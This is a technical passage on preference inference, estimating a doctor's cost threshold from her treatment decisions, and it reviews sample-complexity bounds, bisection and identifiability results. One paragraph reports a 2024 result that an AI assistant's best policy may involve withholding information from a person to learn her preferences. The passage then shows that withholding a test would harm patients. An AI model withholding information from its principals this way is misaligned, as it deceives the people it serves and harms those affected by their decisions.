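With the right c, the hospital makes fewer mistakes of both kinds and reduces its expected loss by more than a quarter. With the misread c, it achieves only a third of that reduction. Compared with the best rule, the misread c leads to 80 more needless treatments and 20 fewer missed heart attacks, or four extra needless treatments for each extra heart attack caught. The doctor would accept at most one and a half.

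The hospital also doesn't need to know c exactly. Every value in (0.30, 0.50] leads to the same rule for these patients, because no group has a q strictly between 0.20 and 0.50. If a new kind of patient arrived with q = 0.35, the rule for that patient would depend on where c lies in that range.

(The Boltzmann estimate of 0.37 leads to the best rule as well. For a hospital that only wants to treat these eight groups well, the wrong description of the doctor would do no harm.)

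### When the best rules are not monotone

A small class can violate the condition. Suppose there are two kinds of patient. Kind A makes up 30% of the population and has q = 0.9, and kind B makes up 70% and has q = 0.5. The doctor has only two protocols, "treat A" and "treat B", so she can't treat everyone or no one.

Under "treat A", 3% of all patients get a needless treatment and 35% have a missed heart attack. Under "treat B", the figures are 35% and 27%. The losses are equal when

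0.03c + 0.35(1 − c) = 0.35c + 0.27(1 − c),

which gives c = 0.2. Below 0.2 she prefers "treat B" and above it she prefers "treat A". So when c passes 0.2, the decision for B patients switches from "treat" to "do not treat", and the decision for A patients switches the other way. The total share of patients treated still falls, from 70% to 30%, as the preliminary fact requires. But neither rule treats everybody whom the other treats, so A patients have no q_H in the sense of Lemma 4.5.

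An observer who overlooks this can wrongly conclude that c is low when an A patient is treated, because treating a patient is ordinarily evidence of a low c. Here, treating an A patient shows that c is at least 0.2.

The decisions are still informative, and the observer can return to step 1, work out the best rule at each c, and keep every c whose best rule agrees with all the decisions. But the values of c that fit may not form a single range, as they always do with a monotone optimal subset. For example, the best rule's decision for a patient could be "treat" at low c, "do not treat" at intermediate c and "treat" again at high c. A decision to treat that patient would then fit two separate ranges of c.

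It is unclear how often this happens with real people, but it can happen with ordinary methods for learning a decision rule. A support vector machine learns a boundary between two groups of cases, and a cost-sensitive version gives the two kinds of error different weights. *Nested support vector machines* reports that the regions these machines learn are not necessarily nested as the weights change, and proposes modified versions that guarantee nesting. These machines minimise a surrogate loss, so the result does not carry over directly to a doctor who minimises the true loss. It does suggest caution about a doctor who reconsiders how much to rely on each finding whenever the stakes change. The problem cannot arise if she only moves the cut-off.

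### When the doctor also slips

Suppose the doctor who ignores the test also makes random slips. Out of 100 patients at each level, she treats 5 at level 1, 27 at level 2, 73 at level 3 and 95 at level 4. (The Boltzmann formula gives these numbers with q_H in place of q, c = 0.4 and β = 10.) At every level she treats some patients and not others, so no value of c fits all of her decisions.

The first three steps stay the same, because slips do not affect q_H. In place of step 4, the observer can choose the c that disagrees with the fewest decisions. A c in (0.30, 0.50] disagrees with 64 of the 400. A c in the next range below or above disagrees with 110, and more extreme values disagree with even more. This method recovers the correct range as long as she makes the better choice more than half of the time at every level and the observer sees enough patients. Fitting the Boltzmann formula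 to q_H gives a single number, 0.4, but relies on the noise having exactly that form. With either method, the observer should check that the disagreements look like slips, since they can also mean that the class is wrong.

A different assumption is that she errs only in close cases, when q_H differs from c by less than η. Then every patient she treats has a q_H above c − η, and every patient she leaves untreated has a q_H below c + η. So c lies between η below the highest q_H among untreated patients and η above the lowest q_H among treated patients.

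*Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) makes a similar assumption in a related problem, where an expert compares whole decision rules by their rates of correct and incorrect decisions. She may answer wrongly whenever the values of the two rules differ by less than ε_Ω. The paper proves that the error in the recovered trade-off is then at most

√2 ε + (2/k₀)√(2k₁ε_Ω),

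where ε is the tolerance of the search, and k₀ and k₁ are constants that depend on the problem. The second term grows with the square root of the noise, so a hundredth of the noise still leaves a tenth of that term. The reason is probably the same as for nearly optimal doctors, whose loss hardly changes near the best cut-off.

An observer who can choose which patients the doctor sees can use probabilistic bisection, a procedure from Robertson and colleagues that accounts for slips from the start. The observer starts with a probability distribution over the possible thresholds, shows the doctor a case at the median, and shifts probability towards the side her decision supports. A confidence weight α, between one half and 1, determines how much probability to shift. Robertson and colleagues apply this procedure to q, but the observer can use q_H when the doctor's class is known.

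With α = 0.8 and all thresholds equally likely at first, the initial case has q_H = 0.5. Say the doctor treats. The observer multiplies the probability density below 0.5 by 1.6 and the density above it by 0.4 (that is, by 2α and 2(1 − α)), which moves the median to about 0.31. If she does not treat a patient with that q_H, the density above 0.31 gets the factor 1.6 and the density below it gets 0.4, and the median moves up to about 0.43. Because no threshold ever drops to zero probability, later decisions can make up for a slip. (In the paper's printed algorithm the two factors are the other way round, which contradicts the explanation in its text.)

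For experts who often make mistakes, Robertson and colleagues add a majority vote. The observer shows the doctor several cases at the same level and updates the distribution only once the majority is clear enough to justify the confidence α. Voting removes only errors that vary from one case to the next. If the observer has mistakenly used q for a doctor who ignores the test, that doctor will give the same answer about level 3 patients with a negative test every time, so voting will not correct the error.

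## How many decisions are needed, and which ones tell the most

More decisions do not always narrow the range for c, as with the doctor who ignores a test. How precisely and how quickly an observer can learn c depends on how many patients have a q_H close to c. Laidlaw and Russell give a guarantee based on this for a doctor who always follows the best rule in a known class with a monotone optimal subset.

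### How many decisions are enough

Let ε be the largest error in c that the observer will accept, and δ the acceptable probability of a larger one. Theorem 4.7 requires a minimum density of patients, p_c, on both sides of the threshold. At least a share p_c ε of patients must have a q_H above c by no more than ε, and at least the same share must have a q_H below c by no more than ε. Suppose the observer sees the doctor's decisions on a random sample of m patients, where

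m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c ε).

(The logarithm is natural.) Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every value of c that fits all her decisions is within ε of the true value.

The proof needs one patient just above the threshold and one just below. The doctor treats a patient whose q_H is between c and c + ε, so an estimate that fits her decisions can't be higher than that patient's q_H, and therefore can't exceed c + ε. She does not treat a patient whose q_H is between c − ε and c, which keeps the estimate from falling below c − ε. The estimate can be off by more than ε only if one of these two kinds of patient never appears. For each kind, the probability that none of the m patients belongs to it is at most

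(1 − p_c ε)^m ≤ exp(−p_c ε m).

The probability that at least one kind is missing is at most twice this, and 2 exp(−p_c ε m) is at most δ once m reaches the bound.

Let ε and δ both be 0.05. If q_H is spread evenly from 0 to 1, then p_c = 1 and 74 decisions are enough. If q_H is spread this way for only a tenth of patients, and the rest are either certainly healthy or certainly having a heart attack, then p_c = 0.1 and the number rises to 738. Raising confidence by halving δ adds only about 14 decisions when p_c = 1, whereas halving ε doubles the total.

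For the doctor who ignores the test, a quarter of patients have a q_H of 0.30 and a quarter have 0.50. Her threshold c is 0.4, so the condition holds for ε = 0.1, and 15 decisions are enough. The condition fails for ε = 0.05 because no patient has a q_H within 0.05 of c.

Theorem 4.2 gives the same formula for an optimal doctor, with q in place of q_H. If the observer knows the class, a doctor's systematic errors therefore change the number of decisions only through their effect on p_c. (The rate is slower when the observer has several candidate classes.)

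An error of 0.05 in c can matter more for some doctors than for others. If a doctor's true c is 0.4, the observer learns only that the doctor considers a missed heart attack between 1.2 and 1.9 times as bad as a needless treatment. If the true c is 0.1, the range is 5.7 to 19 times. Narrowing that range to roughly 8 to 10 requires ε = 0.01, which takes 369 decisions even when p_c = 1.

### Why no method can do much better

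The lower bound in Theorem 4.11 of Laidlaw and Russell shows that the number of decisions in Theorem 4.2 is the smallest possible, up to a constant factor. The proof compares two preferences that the data may not distinguish.

Suppose again that q is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and consider two optimal doctors, one with c = 0.35 and the other with c just above 0.45. They disagree only about patients with q between these values, who make up about 10% of patients. The probability that none of the m observed patients falls in this range is about 0.9^m, and in that case the two doctors' decisions are identical. Whatever method the observer uses, the estimate cannot be within 0.05 of both values of c. So for at least one of these doctors, the probability of an error above 0.05 is at least half of 0.9^m. After 21 decisions this lower bound is still above 5%, so every method needs at least 22 decisions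 to bring the probability down to 5%. With p_c = 0.1, the same argument gives about 230.

Much of the gap between 22 and 74 arises because Theorem 4.2 covers every estimate that fits the decisions, including those at the edge of the range. An observer who takes the midpoint of that range does better, because the midpoint is off by more than ε only if the nearest patient on one side of c is more than 2ε further away than the nearest on the other side. For evenly spread patients, this has a probability of about (1 − 2p_c ε)^m, which falls below 5% after 29 decisions.

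### If the doctor is still learning

These counts assume that the doctor follows the same rule throughout. If she treated patients with a q_H of 0.30 in her first months and later stopped treating such patients, her whole record may not fit any value of c. The observer could drop the early decisions, but would have to know when her rule stopped changing.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier work on modelling people's errors, including Laidlaw and Russell's, assumes a fixed policy. The paper studies an observer who watches someone find out what they like, such as a film viewer trying out genres. In one of its models, the observer knows only that the learner's average regret (the reward lost per step compared with the best choice) shrinks to zero. The observer can then learn which option is best by guessing the one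 the learner chose last. But for any method of estimating the rewards themselves, there is a learner for which the total error grows in proportion to the number of steps.

In their other model, the learner makes Boltzmann choices based on estimates that converge to the true rewards. An observer who knows β can recover the rewards from how often the learner picks each option, because the frequencies depend on how much better one option is than another. A film viewer who ends up always choosing the favourite doesn't reveal how much better it is. The doctor's c is easier to infer in one respect, because she sees patients with different values of q_H and so compares c with a different number each time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't study thresholds of this kind, so their results don't establish how many decisions an observer would need from a doctor who is still learning.

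### Obvious cases reveal nothing about an optimal doctor

An observer cannot identify an optimal doctor's preference if q is always 0 or 1, because all optimal doctors then decide alike (Laidlaw and Russell, Corollary 4.12). Doctors with c = 0.1 and c = 0.9 would produce the same data, and any estimate is at least 0.4 away from one of these values. So for at least one of these two doctors, the observer's error is at least 0.4 with probability at least one half, no matter how many patients are in the data.

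We can measure how much the observer learns from a decision in any case, from obvious to close. Suppose all values of the threshold c are equally likely at first. Then the doctor treats a patient with probability q_H, because that is the share of possible thresholds at or below q_H. A yes-or-no decision carries at most one bit of information, which it reaches at q_H = 0.5, when both answers are equally likely. It carries about 0.19 bits at q_H = 0.97 and none at 0 or 1.

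Once the observer knows more about c, the most informative cases are those near the current estimate rather than those near 0.5. If c is almost certainly below 0.1, the decision to treat a patient with q_H = 0.5 is a foregone conclusion, although the diagnosis is as uncertain as it can be. (Obvious cases still have a use, since a doctor who leaves a certain heart attack untreated is not optimal.)

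### A doctor who ignores decisive evidence

The condition in Theorem 4.7 concerns q_H, not q, so we can infer that the relevant uncertainty is what remains given the information the doctor uses. A doctor who ignores part of the record can therefore reveal her c even when the full record leaves no uncertainty in any case.

Suppose a new test detects heart attacks perfectly. An optimal doctor follows the test, so the observer learns nothing about c from her decisions. Another doctor ignores the test and uses the four symptom levels from the earlier example, with the same values of q_H. If she treats patients at the upper two levels, the observer again learns that c is in (0.30, 0.50].

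When a decision maker ignores evidence, it doesn't always help the observer. If a doctor looks at no evidence, her q_H is the overall share of patients who are having a heart attack, which is the same for every patient. Her decisions then show only whether her c is above or below this share.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found a similar pattern in simulations of sequential decisions. They generated 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions each, simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, and computed how well an observer who knows the exact irrationality can infer the reward. With enough data, seven of the eight kinds led to better inference than rational behaviour at one or more strengths. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses. They also proved that in some cases rational behaviour carries no information about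 the reward, while some irrational behaviour carries as much as possible. In their driving example, a rational driver acts the same way whether they prefer high or low speed, but a short-sighted driver starts to overtake only if they prefer high speed.

None of the simulated people ignored evidence in the way the doctor does, so the simulations support the general idea rather than the specific inference. The advantage also depends on the observer having the right model, because an observer who wrongly assumed that the second doctor used the perfect test would see only unexplained mistakes.

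An observer who controls what the doctor sees might even have a reason to hide the test. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI assistant that shares a person's goals but does not fully know them. It proves that if the person chooses whatever has the best immediate outcome, the assistant's best policy may involve withholding information from her, because her choice without it reveals what she prefers. The assistant has no such reason if she plays the game optimally, which can include using her actions to signal her preferences, or if she can tell the assistant what she prefers.

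Withholding the perfect test from the doctor in order to learn c harms patients. With the test, she would make no mistakes. Without it, as before, she treats 20% of all patients needlessly and misses heart attacks in 10%. Learning c to within 0.1 takes 15 decisions, which would include an average of three needless treatments and one and a half missed heart attacks. As long as the test is available, the hospital doesn't need to know c to treat these patients well.

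### Choosing the cases

An observer who can choose which cases to show the doctor needs far fewer decisions, and can use invented or past cases so that no patient is at risk. Robertson and colleagues analyse this setting as a game between a person and a machine, which they call cooperative inverse decision theory. The machine shows cases, the person answers, and both receive the same payoff at the end, −|ĉ − c|, where c is the person's threshold and ĉ is the machine's estimate of it. The person already knows c, so her aim is to teach it to the machine.

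Their Theorem 4.1 makes three further assumptions:

- The machine can find a case with any desired value of q between 0 and 1.
- All values of c are equally likely at the start.
- The person can tell without error whether q is above or below c.

Under these conditions, it is optimal for the person to answer according to her true threshold and for the machine to use the bisection procedure from the previous section with full confidence in each answer (α = 1). After each truthful answer, the machine's beliefs are spread evenly over a shorter interval. If the machine splits this interval at a fraction τ of its length, the expected remaining length is τ² + (1 − τ)² times the original. This is smallest at τ = 1/2, where each answer halves the interval. No scheme based on yes-or-no answers can do better, because n answers can lead to at most 2^n different estimates, and bisection spaces these evenly.

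An observer who knows the hypothesis class can bisect on q_H instead of q. The table is for a doctor with c = 0.4 who makes no slips.

| Question | q_H of the case | Her answer | Remaining range for c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Treat | (0, 0.5] |
| 2 | 0.25 | Do not treat | (0.25, 0.5] |
| 3 | 0.375 | Do not treat | (0.375, 0.5] |
| 4 | 0.4375 | Treat | (0.375, 0.4375] |

The midpoint of the last range is about 0.406. Whatever her c, four answers leave an interval of length 1/16, so the midpoint is off by at most 0.031. Theorem 4.7 requires at least 74 decisions to reach ε = 0.05 with 95% confidence, while four questions reach it with certainty. For ε = 0.001, it requires 3,689 decisions, compared with 9 questions. Robertson and colleagues prove this exponential improvement. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/m after m passively observed decisions, but halves with each bisection question.

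The density p_c no longer affects the number of questions, but it does affect how many records the observer must search to find suitable cases. In their simulations, Robertson and colleagues used the cases in the dataset closest to the desired value.

Random slips weaken the advantage, and how much depends on where they occur. If the doctor answers correctly with a fixed probability above one half, even in very close cases, the error still shrinks geometrically (Theorem 4.4). But a Boltzmann doctor slips most often in close cases, which are the ones that bisection selects. With β = 10, she answers correctly 73% of the time when q_H differs from c by 0.1, and a majority vote needs about ten answers to be right with 95% probability. When the difference is 0.01, she is right only 52.5% of the time, and the vote needs about a thousand answers. For answers that become noisier near the threshold,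 Theorem 4.5 guarantees only a rate slower than one over the square root of the number of answers.

In the breast cancer simulations described earlier, the choice of cases made a large difference. For decision makers who used 15 of the 30 features, the average error with randomly selected cases was 0.176 after 15 decisions and 0.174 after 30. With chosen cases, it was 0.063 and then 0.046. It is surprising that the error with random cases barely fell, since twice as many decisions should roughly halve it, but perhaps few cases in this small dataset lie near the threshold. Robertson and colleagues measured the error against the threshold that passive IDT infers from the whole training set, so the comparison shows how fast each method approaches that threshold, not whether it matches the decision maker's preferences.

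### Do answers to questions match real decisions?

People may judge a described trade-off differently from one they face in practice, a difference known as the description-experience gap. Laidlaw and Russell give this as one reason to observe people rather than question them. Robertson and colleagues also cite it in favour of their method, arguing that people find it easier to decide concrete cases than to compare abstract error rates, as some other methods of eliciting preferences require.

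This answers only part of the worry. A doctor who judges cases on a screen doesn't have to weigh an abstract trade-off, but no patient is at risk either. She may also take more time and read the ECG she would skip on a busy night. Her hypothesis class would then differ from the one she uses at work, and an observer who computed q_H from the usual class would misread her answers.

The doctor also knows that she is teaching a machine, and Robertson and colleagues allow for this in their model. Suppose the machine estimates the point at which she treats half of the cases. Her ordinary answers would put this point at 0.45, but she considers 0.4 correct. To make the machine learn 0.4, she has to change her answers for cases between 0.4 and 0.45. Robertson and colleagues measure the description-experience gap by the size of this region. They argue that a voting procedure removes any reason to answer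 untruthfully, both for an expert who makes random mistakes and for a group of experts. It is unclear how large the gap would be among doctors.

If the doctor has already seen many patients, the observer can get some of the benefit of bisection without asking her anything. Suppose the hospital has records of 738 past patients, and looking up her decision means reading a patient's file by hand. The observer can compute q_H for every patient from the findings alone, sort the patients by q_H, and look up her decision for the one in the middle. If she treated that patient, the observer next checks the middle of the lower half, otherwise the middle of the upper half, and so on. Ten files are enough to find where she starts to treat, and they give the same range for c as reading all 738. This method requires a doctor who never slips, and it doesn't reduce the number of patients she must have seen,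 but it uses only decisions she made in practice.

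## When several hypothesis classes are possible

An observer who has only a list of candidate classes can compute q_H for each candidate and discard those for which no value of c fits the doctor's decisions. If several candidates remain, each may imply a different c, and sometimes even unlimited decisions leave more than one. (With no restriction on the candidates at all, no amount of data would determine c.)

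### Two doctors with identical decisions

In Lemma D.3, Laidlaw and Russell describe two people who each look at only one feature. The first has c = 2/5 and says yes when feature 1 is high enough. The second has c = 3/5 and says yes when feature 2 is high enough. Both set their cut-off at zero. In the data the two features always have the same sign, so the two people make the same decision in every case.

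Here is one distribution that produces these values, with an ECG score x₁ and a blood-test score x₂ as the features. Half of the patients have two positive scores, spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1. The other half have two negative scores, spread in the same way between −1 and 0. The probability of a heart attack is

q = 0.35 + 0.5x₁ + 0.1x₂ if both scores are positive,

q = 0.65 + 0.1x₁ + 0.5x₂ if both are negative.

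The first doctor sees only x₁, so her q_H is the average of q over x₂. When the scores are positive, x₂ averages 0.5, which gives 0.4 + 0.5x₁. When they are negative, x₂ averages −0.5, which gives 0.4 + 0.1x₁. Both expressions increase with x₁ and equal 0.4 at x₁ = 0, so with c = 0.4 she treats exactly the patients with a positive ECG score. For the second doctor, the average over x₁ is 0.6 + 0.1x₂ for positive scores and 0.6 + 0.5x₂ for negative ones. With c = 0.6, the second doctor treats exactly the patients with a positive blood-test score, and these are the same patients the first doctor treats.

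The first doctor thinks a missed heart attack is the worse mistake, and the second thinks a needless treatment is. Their records are identical, so any estimate of c is off by at least 0.1 for one of them. An observer who knew which score the doctor used could learn c to within 0.05 from 74 decisions, because p_c = 1 for both doctors. A decision about one invented patient with a clearly positive ECG score and a clearly negative blood test would also distinguish the two doctors, if they decided about invented patients as they do about real ones.

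This kind of confusion cannot arise when one class contains the other. Suppose a doctor's rule is the best in the smaller class at c and also the best in the larger class at some other value ĉ. Every rule in the smaller class is also in the larger one, so none of them is better than her rule at ĉ. Her rule is then the best in the smaller class at both values, which is impossible if some patients have a q_H between c and ĉ.

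### Minimum disagreement

To rule out coincidences like the one in Lemma D.3, Laidlaw and Russell measure how well one class can imitate a rule from another. Take the doctor's rule h and find the rule in another class H̃ that comes closest to it. The share of patients for whom even this rule makes a different decision is the minimum disagreement:

MD(h, H̃) = min P(h̃(x) ≠ h(x)), over all rules h̃ in H̃.

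For the ECG doctor with c = 0.4, the minimum disagreement with the blood-test class is zero, since a blood-test cut-off at zero reproduces all her decisions. If her c were 0.39, she would move her ECG cut-off to −0.1 and treat another 5% of patients. No blood-test cut-off picks out those patients. The cut-off at zero is still the closest match, so the minimum disagreement is 0.05.

The blood-test class therefore imitates her perfectly at her own c, but not at values close to it. The condition that excludes this is MD-smoothness. Write h_c for the best rule in her class at her true c, and h_c′ for the best rule at some other value c′. The candidate classes and the patient population are α-MD-smooth if, for every candidate class H̃ and every c′,

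MD(h_c′, H̃) ≤ (1 + α|c′ − c|) × MD(h_c, H̃).

In the example, the condition fails for every α because the right-hand side is always zero, while the left-hand side is 0.05 at c′ = 0.39.

This changes if even a few patients have scores of opposite signs. Suppose 1% of patients do, half with each combination, and their risk depends on the ECG alone (0.4 + 0.5x₁ or 0.4 + 0.1x₁, as before). The ECG doctor's rules stay the same, but the minimum disagreement is now 0.01 at c = 0.4 and 0.059 at c′ = 0.39. It grows by a factor of 5.9 when c changes by 0.01, so α must be at least 490. If 10% of patients have scores of opposite signs, the minimum disagreement goes from 0.10 to 0.14, and α = 40 is enough.

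### How many decisions are enough

Theorem 4.10 gives a guarantee for an observer who picks any candidate class and any value ĉ for which the best rule fits all the observed decisions. It assumes MD-smoothness and a monotone optimal subset. There must also be enough patients near the threshold, with a share of at least p_c ξ within every distance ξ up to ε on each side. Then ĉ is within ε of c, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of decisions is

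m ≥ Õ[(α/ε + 1/ε²) × (d + log(1/δ)) / p_c].

The symbol Õ means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so it shows how the number grows but not its exact value.

The quantity d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of all the candidate rules taken together, which is the largest number of patients for whom the rules can produce every possible pattern of decisions. For cut-offs on the ECG score it is 1, because with two patients no cut-off treats only the one with the lower score. Adding cut-offs on the blood test raises it to 2. If one patient has the higher ECG score and the other has the higher blood-test score, the rules can treat either of them alone, both or neither. With three patients this is impossible, because at least one of them has the highest value on neither score, and no rule treats that patient alone. When d is higher, more rules can fit the observed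 decisions by chance.

The smoothness constant α matters only when it is larger than about 1/ε. For ε = 0.05, the term 1/ε² is 400, while α/ε is 800 when 10% of patients have scores of opposite signs and at least 9,800 when 1% do. The observer can still eventually learn c when the candidate classes rarely disagree, but needs many more observations.

The main difference from the known-class case is how the number of decisions depends on ε. Halving ε doubles the number when the class is known, but roughly quadruples it when the class is unknown and 1/ε² is the larger term. Going from ε = 0.05 to ε = 0.01 then takes about 25 times as many decisions, compared with 5 times as many for a known class. As long as α/ε is the larger term, the increase is closer to that for a known class.

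The proof compares the doctor's class with the class that the observer picked, which may be the wrong one:

1. VC theory limits how far a rule that fits all m decisions can differ from the doctor's rule on new patients. The two disagree on at most a share η of patients, where η is roughly (d + log(1/δ))/m.
2. Suppose ĉ is too high by more than ε. By smoothness, the observer's class must also contain a close imitation of h_c+ε, the rule the doctor would follow if her preference were c + ε. This imitation disagrees with h_c+ε on a share of at most (1 + αε)η.
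3. For someone whose preference is ĉ, the rule h_c+ε is better than h_c. The two differ on patients with a q_H between c and c + ε, and switching to h_c+ε reduces the expected loss by at least p_c ε²/2.
4. The observer picked a rule that is the best in its class at ĉ, so the imitation of h_c+ε cannot be better than it. The errors of the two imitations must therefore cancel out the whole advantage from step 3. Each disagreement changes the loss by at most 1, which gives p_c ε²/2 ≤ (2 + αε)η.

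Once m is large enough that η < p_c ε²/(4 + 2αε), the last inequality fails, so ĉ cannot be too high by more than ε. The same argument in reverse shows that ĉ cannot be too low by more than ε.

The square comes from step 3. A small shift in the cut-off hardly changes the expected loss, as with nearly optimal doctors. An observer who knows the class sees the change in decisions directly. If the class is unknown, a rule from another class may agree with the doctor on nearly all patients near her threshold and still be the best in its own class at the wrong c, because the difference in expected loss is so small.

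Like many bounds based on VC theory, this one is very loose. If 10% of patients have opposite signs and ε = δ = 0.05, the constants from this sketch and a textbook VC bound give nearly 800,000 decisions. Far fewer should be enough for this pair of classes. A group of 29 patients has a 95% chance of including at least one with opposite signs. The doctor's treatment of that patient usually shows which score she uses, and 74 decisions then locate her cut-off. The theorem also has to cover lists of classes where no single patient reveals so much.

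### Which features does she ignore?

A natural list of candidates contains one class for each set of features the doctor might be using. For the doctor in the earlier example, who goes by the symptom level and ignores the test, the candidates are "symptoms only", "test only" and "both". The observer can rule out "test only" after seeing her treat one patient with a positive test but not another patient who also tested positive. As before, the observer can rule out "both" after seeing her treat a level 3 patient with a negative test and leave a level 2 patient with a positive test untreated.

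Only one patient in eight is at level 2 with a positive test. If patients of every other kind have appeared but none of this kind, two candidates remain: "both", which implies a c in (0.15, 0.20], and "symptoms only", which implies a c in (0.30, 0.50]. It takes 23 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing one who can distinguish between them.

An observer who has to decide earlier could choose the smallest set of features that fits, which gives the right answer here. Laidlaw and Russell analyse this strategy in Lemma E.1. If the doctor uses s features out of n, the number of decisions needed grows with s log n, so features she ignores add little to that number. The set she uses always fits her decisions, so the smallest set that fits has at most s features. The observer can therefore leave out rules that use more than s features when calculating the VC dimension. There are at most n^s sets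 of s features, and the VC dimension grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets, which is at most s log n.

If a doctor sets a cut-off on a single score, the VC dimension is exactly 8 when there are 100 scores to choose from and 15 when there are 10,000. For a cut-off on a weighted sum of s features chosen from n, it is of the order of s log n. The VC dimension stays small only if the rules within each set are reasonably simple. If the doctor can make a separate decision for every combination of s yes-or-no findings, the VC dimension is at least 2^s, the number of combinations.

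Choosing the smallest set would not have helped with the two doctors in Lemma D.3, who each use one feature. So the observer still needs MD-smoothness, and Lemma E.2 gives conditions that guarantee it. In essence there are two:

- Not too many patients are close to the threshold. The share with a q_H between c and c′ is at most K|c′ − c|, for some constant K.
- Every other candidate class disagrees with the doctor's rule on at least a share ζ of patients.

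Changing c to c′ alters the doctor's decisions for at most a fraction K|c′ − c| of patients, so the minimum disagreement can't rise by more than that. Since the minimum disagreement was at least ζ before the change, α = K/ζ is large enough. When 10% of patients have scores of opposite signs, K is 5 and ζ is 0.1, which gives α = 50, more than the 40 that the direct calculation requires.

If a set of features includes all the features she uses and some others, its class contains her own rule, so the minimum disagreement with that class is zero. For sets of features, the second condition therefore makes sense only if we compare her rule with the optimal subset of the other class, meaning the rules that are best in that class for at least one value of c. The proof of Theorem 4.10 also works with this narrower comparison. For the doctor who ignores the test, the rules that use the test optimally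 disagree with hers on at least one patient in eight.

These conditions may not hold for real doctors. Medical findings often occur together, because a heart attack affects several of them at once. Two doctors who rely on different findings may therefore treat almost the same patients, which would make ζ small and α large. The observer can check this before seeing any of the doctor's decisions by computing the best rules for each candidate class and counting how often they disagree.

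### What the lower bounds leave open

Two further theorems in Laidlaw and Russell's appendix give lower bounds on the number of decisions needed. Theorem D.1 describes problems in which this number grows at least in proportion to 1/ε² for every method. This suggests that the quadratic growth comes from the problem rather than from an inefficient method or a loose proof. But α changes with ε in this example. The paper gives α as 200p_c ε, which would be small, but under the paper's own definition of smoothness it is of the order of 1/ε. Theorem D.1 therefore doesn't show on its own that the quadratic growth remains if α stays fixed while ε shrinks.

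Theorem D.2 concerns the VC dimension and shows that the number must grow at least in proportion to d/ε. The paper's prose describes this bound with 1/ε², which would match Theorem 4.10, but the statement and proof of Theorem D.2 both have 1/ε.

If α is small and we ignore logarithms, the guarantee requires on the order of d/ε² samples, while the lower bounds require only the larger of 1/ε² and d/ε. For d = 10 and ε = 0.05, that is 4,000 versus 400. In general, they differ by a factor of d or 1/ε, whichever is smaller. Handling a long list of candidate classes might therefore take far fewer samples than Theorem 4.10 suggests, or there may be harder problems than those in the two lower bounds.

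Later work does not seem to have closed this gap. The nearest result is in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization* (Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues, 2026), which infers the parameters of a person's objective from their choices in different contexts, assuming that those choices follow the objective without error. After T observations, the paper's bound on how often the inferred objective predicts the wrong choice is of order d/T, where d is the number of unknown parameters.

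That result corresponds to step 1 of the proof above. It limits how often the observer mispredicts a decision. The quadratic dependence arises later, in going from accurate predictions to an accurate c. In the extreme case of the two doctors in Lemma D.3, an observer who picks the wrong class predicts every decision correctly but still gets c wrong by 0.2. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who cite the 2021 paper, do not consider a list of candidate classes.

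## Where knowledge of the hypothesis class can come from

An observer can use the doctor's decisions to rule out candidate hypothesis classes, but the list of candidates has to come from another source. Without some restriction on the errors she might make, her decisions fit any preference.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in a general setting in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a complete rule of behaviour π. The planner includes everything about how well or badly the person chooses. For example, "pick the best rule in this hypothesis class" is a planner. The observer knows π perfectly and wants to split it into p and R. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π.

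### Any preference fits any behaviour

For every R and every π, there is a planner p with p(R) = π (Theorem 1). The proof uses the planner that returns π for every reward function.

The same thing happens with less artificial planners. Suppose a doctor treats whenever q is at least 0.4. She may be optimal with c = 0.4. She may also have c = 0.25 and estimate the odds of a heart attack at half their true value, or have c ≈ 0.57 and estimate them at double. All three doctors would treat the same patients, and so would a doctor with any other c between 0 and 1 who multiplies the odds by the right factor.

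Armstrong and Mindermann's Lemma 6 lists three compatible pairs that they call degenerate, because they don't describe a recognisable person:

- The doctor has no preferences (R is zero everywhere), and her planner returns π regardless.
- R is 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for everything else, and her planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. She then never makes a mistake.
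- R is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else, and her planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. She then never does anything right.

Reversing both signs in any compatible pair (p, R) also gives a compatible pair. Let −p be the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. A doctor who wants her patients to get the right treatment and chooses accordingly therefore acts exactly like one who wants them to get the wrong treatment and always picks the option she likes least. Laidlaw and Russell exclude the second doctor by assuming that each mistake has a higher loss than the correct decision, an assumption that no record of her decisions could justify.

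This ambiguity can make a system that acts on the doctor's behalf perform very badly. Whatever policy the system follows, under some reward function its regret (the reward lost compared with the best policy) is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann take this result from earlier work on corrupted reward signals.

For example, under the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies, the best policy might collect 10, the worst 0 and the system's policy 7, which gives the system a regret of 3. If the signs of the rewards are reversed, the best possible total is 0 and the system gets −7, so its regret is 7. The two regrets always add up to the whole gap, here 10, so one of them must be at least 5. The observed behaviour is compatible with both reward functions, so the observer can't rule out the worse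 case.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

A preference for simple explanations does not rule out the degenerate pairs, even though they look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the pair. Given any compatible pair, a program can compute π by applying p to R, which takes little extra code, and then turn π into any of the degenerate pairs with a few more instructions. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair (Proposition 7). Reversing two signs also takes little code, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original (Proposition 8).

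Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, because a planner that ignores its input runs as fast as π. Limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows the first degenerate pair, and limiting only the planner's allows the other two.

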